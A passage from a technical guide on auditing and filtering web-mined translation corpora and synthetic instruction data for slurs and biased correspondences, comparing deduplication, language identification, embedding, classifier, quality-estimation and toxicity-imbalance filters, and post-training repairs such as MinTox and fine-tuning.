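Deduplication usually comes first and keeps only one copy of each pair. Stricter versions also treat two pairs as copies if they differ only in numbers or punctuation, or if they share a run of, say, five words. The example pair survives as a single copy. Still, deduplication is probably the most useful of the filters that need little compute, since it reduces a slur that a spam site has copied onto 900 pages to one pair.

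Length and ratio rules discard very short sentences, pairs in which one side is much longer than the other, and lines that consist mostly of numbers or symbols. They remove fragments, product codes and many misalignments. A slur is about as long as the neutral word it replaces, so the example pair passes. (A minimum of five words would remove the shorter sentence "Our neighbours are Muslims", but it would remove the correct translations of that sentence too.)

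A less common rule, more relevant to harmful correspondences, deletes every pair involving a sentence that has more than one translation. In *Get away with less*, Yadav and Shrivastava (2026) used it to clean Samanantar, a mined English–Hindi corpus in which "she won two gold medals" had several conflicting translations, including one about two bronze medals. If a corpus contained the example sentence twice, once with the neutral word and once with the slur, this rule would remove both pairs. It does nothing about a sentence that occurs only once or always has the slur, and it also deletes good translations that differ only in wording. Yadav and Shrivastava did not use it for Odia, Nepali or Norwegian Nynorsk, which had too little data to spare. An auditor could run the same search without deleting anything and read the cases where the translations differ on an identity term.

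### Language identification

The next filter predicts the language of each side and discards pairs in which either side appears to be in the wrong language. It mainly helps by removing untranslated copies, the type of noise that did the most damage in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments. It cannot catch the example pair because the slur is in the right language.

Filtering by language can also discard much of the good data. In the preprint of their audit, Kreutzer and colleagues tested language classifiers on the CCAligned pairs that their volunteers had labelled. CLD3, a small classifier based on character sequences, had an average precision of only 40.6%. They then trained a stronger classifier and applied it to both sides of the corpora in which fewer than half the pairs were correct. Median precision (the share of the remaining data that was good) rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall (the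 share of the good data that survived) fell by 77.5%. Precision rose from 8% to 80% for Lingala and from 2% to 33% for Oromo, but both lost half of their correct sentences. Their corpora shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and 1,000 respectively, which is probably too few to train on.

Losses like these matter for rare identity terms. If a term has 50 good pairs and the filter discards 77.5% of them, about 11 remain, and the wording on a single website could then determine how the model translates it.

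### Embedding similarity

An embedding filter scores each pair by cosine or margin and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. This removes pairs of unrelated sentences. In an early test on German–English web data, *Filtering and Mining Parallel Data in a Joint Multilingual Space* (2018) found that BLEU rose as the filter got stricter, then fell once the filter discarded too much. The best setting removed almost half the corpus.

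The example pair will probably score well, since only one word is wrong, and the standard tests of encoders would not reveal this weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how high each encoder ranked the correct translation among all the sentences in a test set. The best encoder averaged 0.963, where 1 means the correct translation always came first. But the wrong candidates were other sentences from the test set, and none was the correct translation with one word changed to an insult.

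Encoders' rankings also reflect features unrelated to translation quality. In *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025) used three encoders to rank the same CCMatrix and CCAligned pairs for English, Sinhala and Tamil. They trained a translation system on the top 100,000 pairs of each ranking, then repeated this after cleaning the corpora with combinations of the rules above. The table gives chrF++ scores (overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100) before cleaning and with the best combination.

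| Encoder | Pairs it ranked highest | English to Sinhala, CCMatrix | English to Tamil, CCAligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASER3 | Mostly ordinary text | 30.8 → 36.1 | 40.1 → 43.5 |
| LaBSE | Pairs sharing numbers and dates | 14.5 → 33.9 | 26.0 → 42.0 |
| XLM-R | Short pairs sharing numbers, acronyms or web addresses | 5.6 → 24.2 | 17.4 → 41.7 |

An encoder rates a product code that appears unchanged on both sides as a perfect match, but such a pair is useless for training a translation model. Once the rules had removed these pairs, the choice of encoder mattered much less. For English to Tamil, the gap between the best and worst systems fell from 22.7 points to 1.8. Deduplication alone raised chrF++ by up to 18.57 points, and the largest gain from a combination of rules was 24.34. A single rule does not always help, though, and for Sinhala to Tamil the length-ratio rule cut one XLM-R score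 from 31.0 to 22.8.

Deduplicating the outputs helped more than deduplicating the inputs, and doing both helped most. Removing repeated outputs also helps an auditor by breaking up the spam pattern in which one obscene line is the "translation" of many harmless sentences.

Professional translators labelled 100 pairs from each ranking, with less encouraging results. In XLM-R's English–Tamil ranking of CCMatrix, the rules cut the share of untranslated pairs from 84% to 8%, but the share of wrong translations rose from 6% to 56%. Each training set still had to contain 100,000 pairs, so lower-ranked pairs replaced the ones the rules removed, and many of the replacements were fluent text with the wrong meaning. Wrong translations became more common in all six CCMatrix samples with English on one side. Fernando and colleagues suggest that a filter based on word alignment could remove them.

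### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier, such as ParaCrawl's Bicleaner, learns from pairs labelled good or bad and gives each new pair a score between 0 and 1. It can catch faults too subtle for a simple rule, provided they resemble its bad examples. If its bad examples are mostly mismatched sentences, the example pair will get a good score. A developer could address this by inserting slurs into good translations and adding them to the bad examples.

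Classifiers can also give too much weight to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that three quality classifiers for single-language documents gave higher average scores to the same content after a language model had rewritten it to look like Wikipedia. Polished style may likewise raise the score of a sentence that contains a slur.

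When Ibrahim and colleagues ran Bicleaner on professional translations in 41,412 language directions, it gave them an average score of 0.21, well below ParaCrawl's threshold of 0.7. Bicleaner was probably not designed for most of these languages, but a developer who applied that threshold to all of them would discard many excellent translations.

### Quality estimation

Quality estimation is the most promising of these filters for catching a slur, because it estimates how a person would rate the whole translation, including individual words. It also needs the most computation, so developers tend to run it last. *MERIT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this order for translation from five Southeast Asian languages into Chinese. Its first filters compare features such as length, punctuation and the share of digits, and measure how natural each sentence is. A language model trained on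 expert ratings then scores each pair from 0 to 100, and only pairs above a threshold remain. The final system used 22.8% of the original data.

During training, the scoring model earns full reward for matching the expert's score exactly and half for coming within ten points. If an expert takes off ten points for one offensive word, the model still earns half the reward when it misses the word. A developer who cares about slurs would have to tell the experts to take off many more points for them.

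#### Nine evaluators compared

Ibrahim and colleagues also made the broadest comparison of quality evaluators. They scored the same professional translations with nine evaluators, including Bicleaner, and assumed that a reliable evaluator should score good translations close to 1.

| Evaluator | Average score | Directions in which it scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.62 | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 29.0% |
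| ReMedy | 0.55 | 39.5% |
| COMETKiwi | 0.33 | 0.1% |
| Bicleaner | 0.21 | 0.5% |

No evaluator was best in every translation direction, and in nearly half of them the top two scored within 0.05 of each other. Averaging all nine did not help, because the weak ones lowered the result to 0.46. In 18.3% of directions, even the best evaluator gave professional translations an average score below 0.5. Support for the output language mattered more than support for the input language. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.65 when its documentation listed only the output language as supported, and 0.41 when it listed only the input language. An auditor should therefore check that the evaluator supports the language in which the slur would appear.

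The test contains no bad translations, so an evaluator that gave every pair full marks would get the top score. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not mean an evaluator would reject poor translations. They also did not train any translation systems on filtered data. Their results can help identify evaluators that would discard good pairs, but not which evaluator would detect a slur.

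#### Bias in the scores

The closest evidence on single-word changes comes from *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 quality-estimation systems on English sentences with two human translations that differed only in whether the words for a person were masculine or feminine. When the English did not reveal the person's gender, both translations were equally correct, but most systems scored the masculine one higher. For English to Italian, a typical threshold of 0.8 on one version of COMETKiwi would keep 75% of the masculine translations and only 63% of the feminine ones. Most systems also scored gender-neutral translations lower than gendered ones.

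That study did not test slurs, and a quality model may well score them lower. But if a slur is the older and more common name for a group and the neutral name is recent, the bias could favour the slur. Suppose 52 pairs use the neutral word, 48 use the slur, and a filter keeps them at the same unequal rates, 63% for the neutral word and 75% for the slur. About 33 neutral pairs and 36 slur pairs remain, which makes the slur the most common translation.

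In the same study, when the English sentence did make the gender clear, the best system scored the correct translation higher 93% of the time, even though the two translations could differ by as little as a word ending. Quality estimation can therefore detect very small errors when it has both versions to compare. A filter usually has only one version and a fixed threshold, so a small drop in the score will not remove a pair that is otherwise excellent.

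Prompting a general language model for a score worked less well. When only the preceding sentence revealed the gender, four such models scored the correct and incorrect translations identically in 38% to 85% of cases, partly because they mostly used round numbers such as 85, 90 and 95. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Asking directly whether the output insults anyone would probably also work better than asking for a general quality score, but that amounts to a toxicity filter.

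### How good filtering can concentrate a slur

Even an unbiased filter can increase a slur's share of the data. In the earlier example of a rare term with 50 pairs, a filter that removed all 15 scattered errors but kept the fluent pairs with the slur would leave 35 pairs, and the slur would appear in a larger share of them.

| Output | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation A | 12 (24%) | 12 (34%) |
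| Good translation B | 8 (16%) | 8 (23%) |
| The slur | 15 (30%) | 15 (43%) |
| Fifteen different errors | 15 (30%) | 0 |

The share of good translations has risen from 40% to 57%, so the data has improved by ordinary measures. But a system that samples its outputs at random would now produce the slur 43% of the time instead of 30%, and a system that always picks the most probable output would still produce the slur, as it would have before.

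### Why average scores miss the problem

Developers normally choose filters by the average score of a translation system trained on the filtered pairs, as WikiMatrix did for its threshold. A small calculation shows that a slur for one group has little effect on that score.

In the invented corpus of 100 million pairs, an identity term occurs in 12,500 inputs, or one in 8,000. The test set that Fernando and colleagues used has 1,012 sentences. If the term were equally common there, there would be about an 88% chance that no test sentence contained it, in which case the slur could not affect the score.

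Now suppose the term does occur, in two of the 1,012 sentences. The system scores 40 on average, and using the slur costs each of the two translations five points. The average falls by

$$\frac{2\times5}{1012}\approx0.01$$

Even if both translations dropped from 40 to zero, the average would fall by only 0.08. (chrF++ normally pools its counts over the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores, but the effect is similarly small.) Yadav and Shrivastava's rules cut Samanantar from about 8 million pairs to 1.85 million, and chrF++ rose from 52.43 to 53.13. Removing more than three quarters of the corpus changed the score by only 0.7 points, so a developer could not expect to notice from the score whether a filter had removed or kept a thousand pairs with a slur.

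#### The WMT competitions

The best-known contests between filters, held at the annual machine translation conference WMT, have also relied on average scores. The organisers supplied noisy web data, the teams selected the best part, and the organisers ranked the selections by the quality of the systems trained on them.

- In 2018, 17 teams took part, according to Koehn, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering*. They had to pick out the best 1% and 10% of the data.
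- In 2019, 11 teams selected 2% and 10% of Nepali–English and Sinhala–English data, as Chaudhary, Pino and colleagues (2019) report in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Parallel Corpus Filtering*.
- The 2020 task covered Khmer and Pashto, with 4.2 million and 1.0 million pairs to filter, according to *Volctrans Parallel Corpus Filtering System for WMT 2020* (2020).
- In 2023, only two teams entered, and the task covered everything from matching pages to filtering pairs in Estonian and Lithuanian.

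The 2023 task appears to be the last of its kind. The closest task in 2025 was to contribute new or improved datasets (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*), and WMT's programme (2026) lists no filtering task.

Sloto, Thompson and colleagues (2023), who organised the task described in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Parallel Data Curation*, gave the teams a simple baseline that kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Both teams improved on it, one with a dictionary and the other with better alignment and many filters, including a version of Bicleaner. An unofficial entry by the organisers, which only replaced the baseline's cosine score with the margin score, beat both teams on every test set. Sloto and colleagues think the teams' filters would probably improve this entry further.

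To choose its threshold, they tried five amounts of data.

| Pairs kept | Lowest margin score | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 1.048 | 20.6 |
| 3.2 million | 1.027 | 21.2 |
| 4.8 million | 1.019 | 21.1 |
| 6.4 million | 1.013 | 21.0 |
| 8.0 million | 0.900 | 20.8 |

They kept 3.2 million pairs. Had every slur for some small group been among the second 1.6 million, the scores would almost certainly have led to the same choice. The test sentences came from sources such as EU law, parliamentary debates and medical documents, where the complaints and insults that bring out a slur are rare. (The organisers had at least removed websites on public blocklists for pornography, abuse and scams before the contest began, which may have done more against slurs than any of the scoring.)

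#### Testing a filter on slurs

An auditor can test a filter without training anything by reusing the 200 pairs with planted slurs from the detector test. The auditor runs the original and altered versions of each pair through the filter at the developer's threshold. If the filter keeps 180 of the originals and 174 of the altered pairs, it offers almost no protection. If it keeps 120 of the originals and 150 of the altered pairs, it is more likely to keep a pair with the slur than without it, and the developer should not use it for that language.

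The auditor should also count each term's neutral and offensive translations in the real corpus before and after every filter. If the offensive share rises after a filter, that filter caused the rise, even if the average score has also gone up.

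## Filters for toxicity on one side of a pair, and repairs after training

None of the filters above checks for offensive words. A *toxicity-imbalance filter* does. It uses a word list for each language to count the offensive items on each side of a pair, and drops the pair if the counts differ by more than a set number. If $t(x)$ and $t(y)$ are the counts for the input and the output, and $\tau$ is the tolerance, the filter drops the pair when

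$$\lvert t(x)-t(y)\rvert>\tau$$

The example pair about Muslim neighbours has no offensive item in its input and one in its output. If the slur is on the list, the filter drops the pair at a tolerance of zero but keeps it at a tolerance of one. This setting matters because replacing a neutral word with a slur usually changes the count by one.

*No Language Left Behind* recommends dropping only pairs whose counts of toxic items differ by two or more, because its toxicity lists are much more reliable when a sentence contains two matches. This protects good data, but it also keeps the most typical kind of harmful pair, which has a difference of only one.

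Counting can fail even at a tolerance of zero. If the input contains "idiot" and the output omits it but adds a slur for a group, each side has one offensive item and the pair passes the filter. The alignment check from the corpus search would catch this pair.

The same software can instead drop every pair that contains offensive text, including faithful translations. *No Language Left Behind* decided against this for most of its data because the model would then fail to translate such words correctly, "even under benign usage". For example, a newspaper report of racist abuse may need to quote the insult.

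Translation models already omit some offensive content. *Seamless* (2023) reports a test in which employees tried to provoke serious errors in a family of speech and text translation models. In one model, 48% of the toxicity errors removed offensive content and about 25% added it. In a related model, 28% removed it and 56% added it, though the testers did not necessarily use the same prompts. Deleting all offensive text from the training data would probably make models remove offensive content more often.

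### Four versions of the same data

In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues compared these choices for translation from English into eight languages, counting the two Chinese scripts separately. For each language, they trained one system on each of four versions of the data. The table shows how much toxicity the word lists detected in the translations.

| Output language | No filter | Tolerance of one | Tolerance of zero | All offensive text removed |
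|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |
| Total | 17,080 | 14,007 | 1,853 | 1,304 |

The counts are too large to come from the thousand or so sentences of FLORES-200, so they presumably come from the HolisticBias templates.

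A tolerance of one reduced the total by 18%, while a tolerance of zero reduced it by 89%. We would expect this gap if most of the harmful pairs contain a single offensive item. Removing all offensive text reduced the total by 92%, so nearly all the benefit came from removing the unbalanced pairs.

With the tolerant filter, detected toxicity rose by 18% to 29% in Basque, Traditional Chinese and Western Persian. Chance is the most likely explanation, since the table reports one system per version and results vary between training runs. If so, chance could also explain modest improvements, such as the 18% reduction in Kinyarwanda. It is very unlikely to explain the strict filter's reductions of at least 81% in every language.

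The unfiltered French system looks faulty. It scored 46.4 chrF, against about 63 for the three filtered French systems, while the gap in every other language is under one point. Its 7,168 detections are therefore a poor baseline, and they make up 42% of the unfiltered total. Without French, the totals are 9,912, 7,936, 887 and 122, which lead to the same conclusion about tolerance.

French is also the only language in which removing all offensive text did worse than the strict filter. The training data should have contained none of the offensive words on the lists, yet 1,182 appeared in the translations. The system may have assembled them from pieces of harmless words.

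The experiment's main weakness is that it used the same word lists for filtering and scoring, so it would neither remove nor count a slur missing from the lists. The 89% therefore applies only to listed words. The team describes these as initial experiments and reports no human check of the translations.

Except in French, no filter changed chrF by more than 0.8 points, so filtering did little damage to the translation of ordinary formal text. FLORES-200 contains almost no offensive text, so the scores don't measure whether a system trained without any could still translate an insult.

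### Tests inside larger pipelines

*No Language Left Behind* also compared systems before and after filtering, for translation to and from English in five languages. Toxicity filtering was only one part of the pipeline, which also removed duplicates and checked embedding scores, sentence lengths and languages. The filters removed about half the training pairs for translation out of English. Translation quality rose in nine of the ten directions and stayed the same in the other.

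The number of offensive items in the translations fell only from 208 to 197 after filtering. Twi accounts for most of them, with 138 before and 136 after, which could mean that the Twi word list contains a common harmless word. The count for Venetian rose from 14 to 22. The team concludes that filtering "tends to reduce" toxicity, but a 5% drop is weak evidence, and there is no way to tell how much of it came from the toxicity filter.

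The *Seamless* models also used a tolerance of one, with transcripts used in place of speech. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes an earlier version, reports 63% less added toxicity than OpenAI's Whisper in the languages both cover, and says the filter may have contributed. The two models differ in many other ways, and judging by the four-version experiment, a filter this tolerant probably explains only a small part of the difference.

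### Harmless text that the filter deletes

Setting the tolerance to zero, the obvious response, makes false alarms much more damaging. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) tried the *No Language Left Behind* filter on 4.1 billion sentence pairs in 156 languages. It flagged more than 3% of the data in 40 of the languages. After looking at what it was removing, the team judged the filter unusable in most cases.

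In Chinese and Korean, the filter removed a lot of pornography, but in most of the other languages it removed sentences containing a harmless word that is spelled the same as an offensive one. In Indonesian, Urdu, Tajik, Persian and Norwegian, the data included translations of the Qur'an, and the word lists contained religious words such as "mercy", "purity" and the term for an unbeliever.

A toxicity filter based on a word list is especially bad for an audit of how a corpus translates the word for Muslims, since it would delete respectful religious text and keep any slur missing from the list. In an invented example, 1,000 of a term's 12,500 pairs (8%) contain a slur.

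- If the filter catches 700 of the slurs and wrongly deletes 3% of the good pairs, the slur's share falls to 2.6%.
- If the slur is not on the list, and 30% of the good pairs contain a harmless word that is, the slur's share rises to 11%.

Kudugunta and colleagues had more success on Chinese web pages with a list of strings typical of pornography, which they collected by reading through the data. Deleting every page that contained one of these strings removed 17% of the pages in their single-language corpus and 56% of its size.

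A developer could combine these lessons by setting a tolerance of zero for a short list of slurs, checked by native speakers, and a tolerance of one for the long list of profanity, insults and body parts. Matches on slurs are usually correct, so this should remove most listed slurs without deleting text from the Qur'an. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a mined corpus, so the developer should have speakers read 200 of the deleted pairs before accepting the result.

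### The cost to language by and about minorities

Studies of general language models show that deleting offensive text more broadly can cause problems. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API to score the English web pages in a training corpus. For each of three thresholds, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the pages that scored below it. They then gave each model the beginnings of sentences and generated 25 continuations per beginning. The last two columns show how often the API rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

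| Highest score allowed in training | Pages kept | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| No limit, but outputs filtered | 100% | 31% | 5% |

Filtering the training data clearly helped, but even discarding 78% of the pages left a lot of toxicity. The model in the last row did better without discarding any data. It generated up to four versions of each continuation, and a separate classifier chose one.

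The same classifier filtered the training data and scored the results, so the training rows have the same weakness as the translation experiment. Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the outputs. The ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, but people often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong filtering.

Filtering also made the models worse at writing about marginalised groups, even positively, and at writing in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same kind of damage for African American English and for sentences that mention minorities. It traced the problem to biased labels in toxicity classifiers' training data, which cause the classifiers to treat dialect and identity terms as signs of toxicity.

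More recently, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on English web pages from 2024 and counted how many sentences naming a known person each one removed. The word list behind C4, a widely used web corpus, removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. The profanity-check classifier removed 0.89% and 0.21%, respectively. A list of hate terms removed 0.9% of the sentences naming women with origins in formerly colonised countries, its highest rate among the study's four groups.

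Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. That holds for most of the toxicity filters, although Perspective API removed 0.11% to 0.13% for every group. The two quality filters removed much more text and affected men more. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check whether the deleted sentences were offensive and did not train any models, so their results measure lost mentions but not the harm that follows. They cite research from 2024 in which removing toxic text made language models worse at recognising toxicity.

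An imbalance filter should do less of this damage, because it keeps an offensive sentence if the translation is equally offensive. This works only if the two languages' word lists match. If the English list includes a reclaimed slur but the Spanish list lacks its counterpart, the filter would delete accurate translations of what members of the group write about themselves. Term counts before and after filtering should therefore include the words that groups use for themselves.

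Some datasets are unbalanced on purpose. Several projects pair offensive sentences with polite rewrites to train a model to remove insults. An imbalance filter would delete most of these pairs, and a search for lopsided word pairings would flag many of them as faults. Developers should label such pairs and exempt them from the filter. They should also keep the pairs out of ordinary translation data, where they would train the model to soften insults, and never reverse them, since a reversed pair trains the model to answer a polite sentence with an abusive one.

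### Blocking a slur during translation

If a finished model already produces a slur, retraining it on filtered data may take weeks. A quicker option is to change how the model searches for a translation. MinTox, which Costa-jussà and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in four steps:

1. Translate the sentence normally.
2. Check the translation against the word list. If it contains no listed word, use it.
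3. Otherwise, check the input. If the input also contains a listed word, keep the translation.
4. If the input is clean, ban the offensive word and search for a new translation.

ReSeTOX, from García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, adjusts the model's internal calculations instead of banning words. When it detects added toxicity, it takes one step to reduce

$$L=\alpha L_m+(1-\alpha)L_f$$

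where $L_m$ is high when the likely next words are toxic, and $L_f$ is high when the model's predictions have moved far from the original ones. García Gilabert and colleagues gave $L_f$ a weight of 0.8, to keep the translation faithful. The step changes only temporary values for the current sentence, so the model itself stays the same.

The MinTox team compared both methods on a *No Language Left Behind* model with 600 million parameters.

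| Method | Flagged, HolisticBias | Estimated quality, HolisticBias | Flagged, FLORES | BLEU, FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.407% | 3.99 | 0.592% | 17.96 |
| ReSeTOX | 0.232% | 3.33 | 0.585% | 16.59 |
| MinTox | 0.030% | 3.73 | 0.033% | 17.29 |

MinTox removed over 90% of the detected toxicity on both HolisticBias and FLORES. ReSeTOX removed 43% on HolisticBias, less than the 57% average in its paper, and almost nothing on FLORES. Both methods lowered the quality estimates on HolisticBias. The BLEU losses make sense, because most word-list matches in formal text are false alarms, and banning a correct word makes the translation worse.

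Native speakers on the MinTox team also read translations from English speech into Catalan and Spanish that the lists had flagged. Confirmed offensive translations fell by about 90% in both languages, from 231 to 22 in Catalan and from 826 to 76 in Spanish. The later counts include offensive translations that the lists missed after the change. The readers did not check translations that the lists had originally missed.

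MinTox does not always produce a correct translation. In one case, it changed "stupid father" to "robust father" for the English "plump father", which is close enough. In another, a "hearing-impaired girl" became a girl "of the herring". Sometimes it replaced one insult with another that was not on the list, such as the word for a donkey. In Russian, it once used the banned word in a different grammatical case, which was also missing from the list. The model can also produce the same banned word from different pieces, which happened in 9.4% of cases on HolisticBias. Banning every combination of pieces would prevent this.

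Deleting the offensive word from the finished translation is worse, because it can leave sentences like "Hello, I'm a grandfather without". Banning the whole word list from the start removes slightly more toxicity than MinTox does, but it is slower, and in one preliminary test of translation from English it lowered the BLEU score by about one point.

*Seamless* shows why a toxicity repair should not be scored with the same word list it uses. On HolisticBias, adding MinTox reduced the share of speech-to-text translations that the list flagged as toxic from 0.10% to 0.02%. The share flagged by the separate MuTox classifier fell only from 2.84% to 2.81%. The two measurements cover different sets of languages, and some of the classifier's detections are surely false alarms. Still, MinTox changes only translations that contain a listed word, so it cannot fix whatever real toxicity the classifier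 finds in the rest.

#### Why these methods suit some faults better than others

García Gilabert and colleagues found that ReSeTOX works better on hallucinations than on mistranslations learned from misaligned pairs. For such mistranslations, they recommend filtering the data and retraining. Harmful correspondences are mostly mistranslations, so ReSeTOX is a poor choice for them.

Banning a slur can work well if the model has also learned a good translation. In the 50-pair example, banning the slur makes translation A the model's top choice. If nearly all the pairs had contained the slur, the model would have only rare errors left to choose from, and it might produce nonsense or another insult.

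MinTox also leaves a translation unchanged if the input contains any listed word. So if a complaint contains a mild insult and names a group neutrally, the translation can still contain a slur for the group. This gap is serious because WeChat's error appeared in complaints. An auditor who has confirmed a particular slur can close the gap by banning it whenever the input lacks its counterpart, even if the input contains other insults.

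### Fine-tuning on corrected pairs

A more lasting repair is to fine-tune the finished model by training it a little further on corrected pairs. In 2023, García Gilabert and colleagues wrote that filtering the training data was the main method they knew of for reducing added toxicity in translation. They mention fine-tuning only for general language models, so the case for using it in translation rests mostly on how training works.

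Suppose the model chooses between complete outputs and gives each one a score $z$, which it converts into a probability. Training on the correct translation changes the slur's score by

$$\Delta z_{\text{slur}}=-\eta\,p(\text{slur}\mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step. At a probability of 30%, the push against the slur is 30 times as strong as at 1%. Fine-tuning should therefore quickly stop the slur from being the top translation, but it will take much longer to make the slur very rare. A system that picks outputs at random might still produce it occasionally, so it makes sense to keep a ban in place as well.

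The corrected pairs should come from many different sentences. If a few pairs are repeated many times, the model may memorise them, as in the experiments by Raunak and colleagues, without changing how it translates the term elsewhere.

The training mix also needs pairs in which an offensive input has an equally offensive translation. Otherwise, the model may learn to replace real insults with neutral terms. Ordinary pairs should make up most of the mix so that the model does not get worse at translating other text.

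#### Retesting

After any repair, the auditor should run the old and new models on the same tests:

- *New sentences with the term.* These should include complaints and should not appear in the fine-tuning data. If none of 300 varied sentences produces the slur, the rate for that kind of sentence is probably below 1%.
- *Sentences that really contain the slur.* The translation should still be offensive.
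- *Sentences about other groups.* A repair for one group may change how the model translates similar terms.
- *Ordinary text.* The average score should not fall noticeably.

Native speakers should read the first set without relying on the word list, since the model may have switched to an insult that isn't on the list. As in the retraining test, the auditor should also record the slur's probability where it is available.

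### When to delete, correct or keep a pair

The right action depends mainly on whether the two sides match and how many good examples of the term would remain. The cut-off of 300 below is a judgement. Under the sampling plan, people read every pair when there are fewer than 300, so correcting them takes little extra work.

| What the reader finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Offensive words on both sides that translate each other | Keep |
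| A listed word used harmlessly | Keep, and fix the list |
| Two sentences that do not translate each other | Delete |
| A good translation except for a slur, a swapped name or an added accusation, with at least 300 good pairs left for the term | Delete |
| The same fault, with fewer than 300 good pairs left | Correct |
| An insult that the other side omits or softens | Restore the insult or delete the pair |
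| A deliberate rewrite of an offensive sentence | Keep for that task only |

By this rule, the developer would delete the 1,000 pairs that contain a slur from the common term's 12,500, since 11,500 good pairs would remain. For the term with 50 pairs, a native speaker would correct the 15 that contain a slur.

If a filter flags 3% of 100 million pairs, that is three million pairs, too many for people to read. Automatic deletion seems reasonable when the output contains a confirmed slur, an aligner finds no offensive counterpart in the input, and speakers agree with at least 180 of 200 sampled decisions. Otherwise, the developer should keep the pair until someone improves the filter's word list. Each deleted pair should stay in the provenance table with the word that triggered the deletion, so that the developer can restore it if the list turns out to be wrong.

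## Auditing synthetic instruction pairs

A slur in a translation is an error when the source word is neutral. Instruction pairs are harder to judge because a prompt like "Write a story about a Muslim man on a train" has many acceptable answers, and a story in which the man is a thief may be one of them. But if a third of the stories about Muslims include a criminal and almost none of those about Christians do, a model trained on the stories will learn to cast Muslims as criminals, even though no single pair shows the problem.

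Answers can also become shorter or less accurate, or turn into refusals, when only the group named in the question changes. If a developer machine-translated an instruction set, the same offensive word for a group may appear throughout. An auditor can find all of these problems by counting and reading.

### Where repetition enters

The best-known method for generating instructions is *Self-Instruct*, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used to teach GPT-3, an early large language model, to follow requests.

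1. *Seeds.* The team wrote 175 tasks by hand, with one example each.
2. *Prompts.* Each prompt showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the handwritten tasks and two that it had generated earlier, and asked for new ones.
3. *Answers.* GPT-3 wrote an input, where one was needed, and an output for each new instruction.
4. *Filtering.* The software kept an instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity (a measure of shared word sequences) to every existing instruction was below 0.7. It also removed malformed answers, exact copies, and examples with the same input but different outputs.

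This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

With so few seeds, each one has a lot of influence. If a developer sends 10,000 prompts like these, each seed appears in about 340 of them. If the only seed that mentions Muslims is about airport security, that pairing will be in all of those prompts, and the model will probably write many variations on it.

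The similarity filter removes pairs with repeated wording, but it doesn't detect when a group is repeatedly cast in the same role. A story about a Muslim thief and a news report about a Muslim smuggler share few words, so the filter keeps both. Worse, it can remove pairs that would balance the data. "Write a short biography of a Muslim doctor" and "Write a short biography of a Jewish doctor" share seven of their eight words in order, a similarity of 0.875, so the filter discards whichever comes second.

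Sampling can strengthen a preference the teacher already has. Developers often set a *temperature* $T$ below 1, which favours likely outputs. If the teacher gives an output the probability $p(y\mid x)$, it produces that output with probability

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a teacher makes the man on the train a thief with a probability of 40%, and gives three other roles 20% each. At a temperature of 0.7, 47% of its stories will be about a thief. If a student learns that frequency perfectly and generates the next dataset at the same temperature, the share rises to 58%, and one round later to 72%. At a temperature of 1 it would stay at about 40%, and a teacher that always chose the likeliest role would reach 100% immediately. (Real models apply the temperature to each word piece, so the numbers would differ.)

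Some pipelines then have a model score the pairs and keep only the best. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, describe several in which models assess their own answers. A model is unlikely to give a low score to a habit it shares, and models also tend to prefer their own writing. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found evidence that fine-tuning reduces this preference, most with human data and second most with synthetic data from several models. Using data from several teacher models also preserved more variety in the student's output than using data from one. Using several teachers should help against a habit peculiar to one of them, but not against a stereotype they all learned from the web.

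### What the early audits counted

*Self-Instruct* sampled 200 instructions at random from its generated data, with one example each, and one of the researchers labelled them. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in only 54%. Yet fine-tuning on the generated data raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 ROUGE-L.

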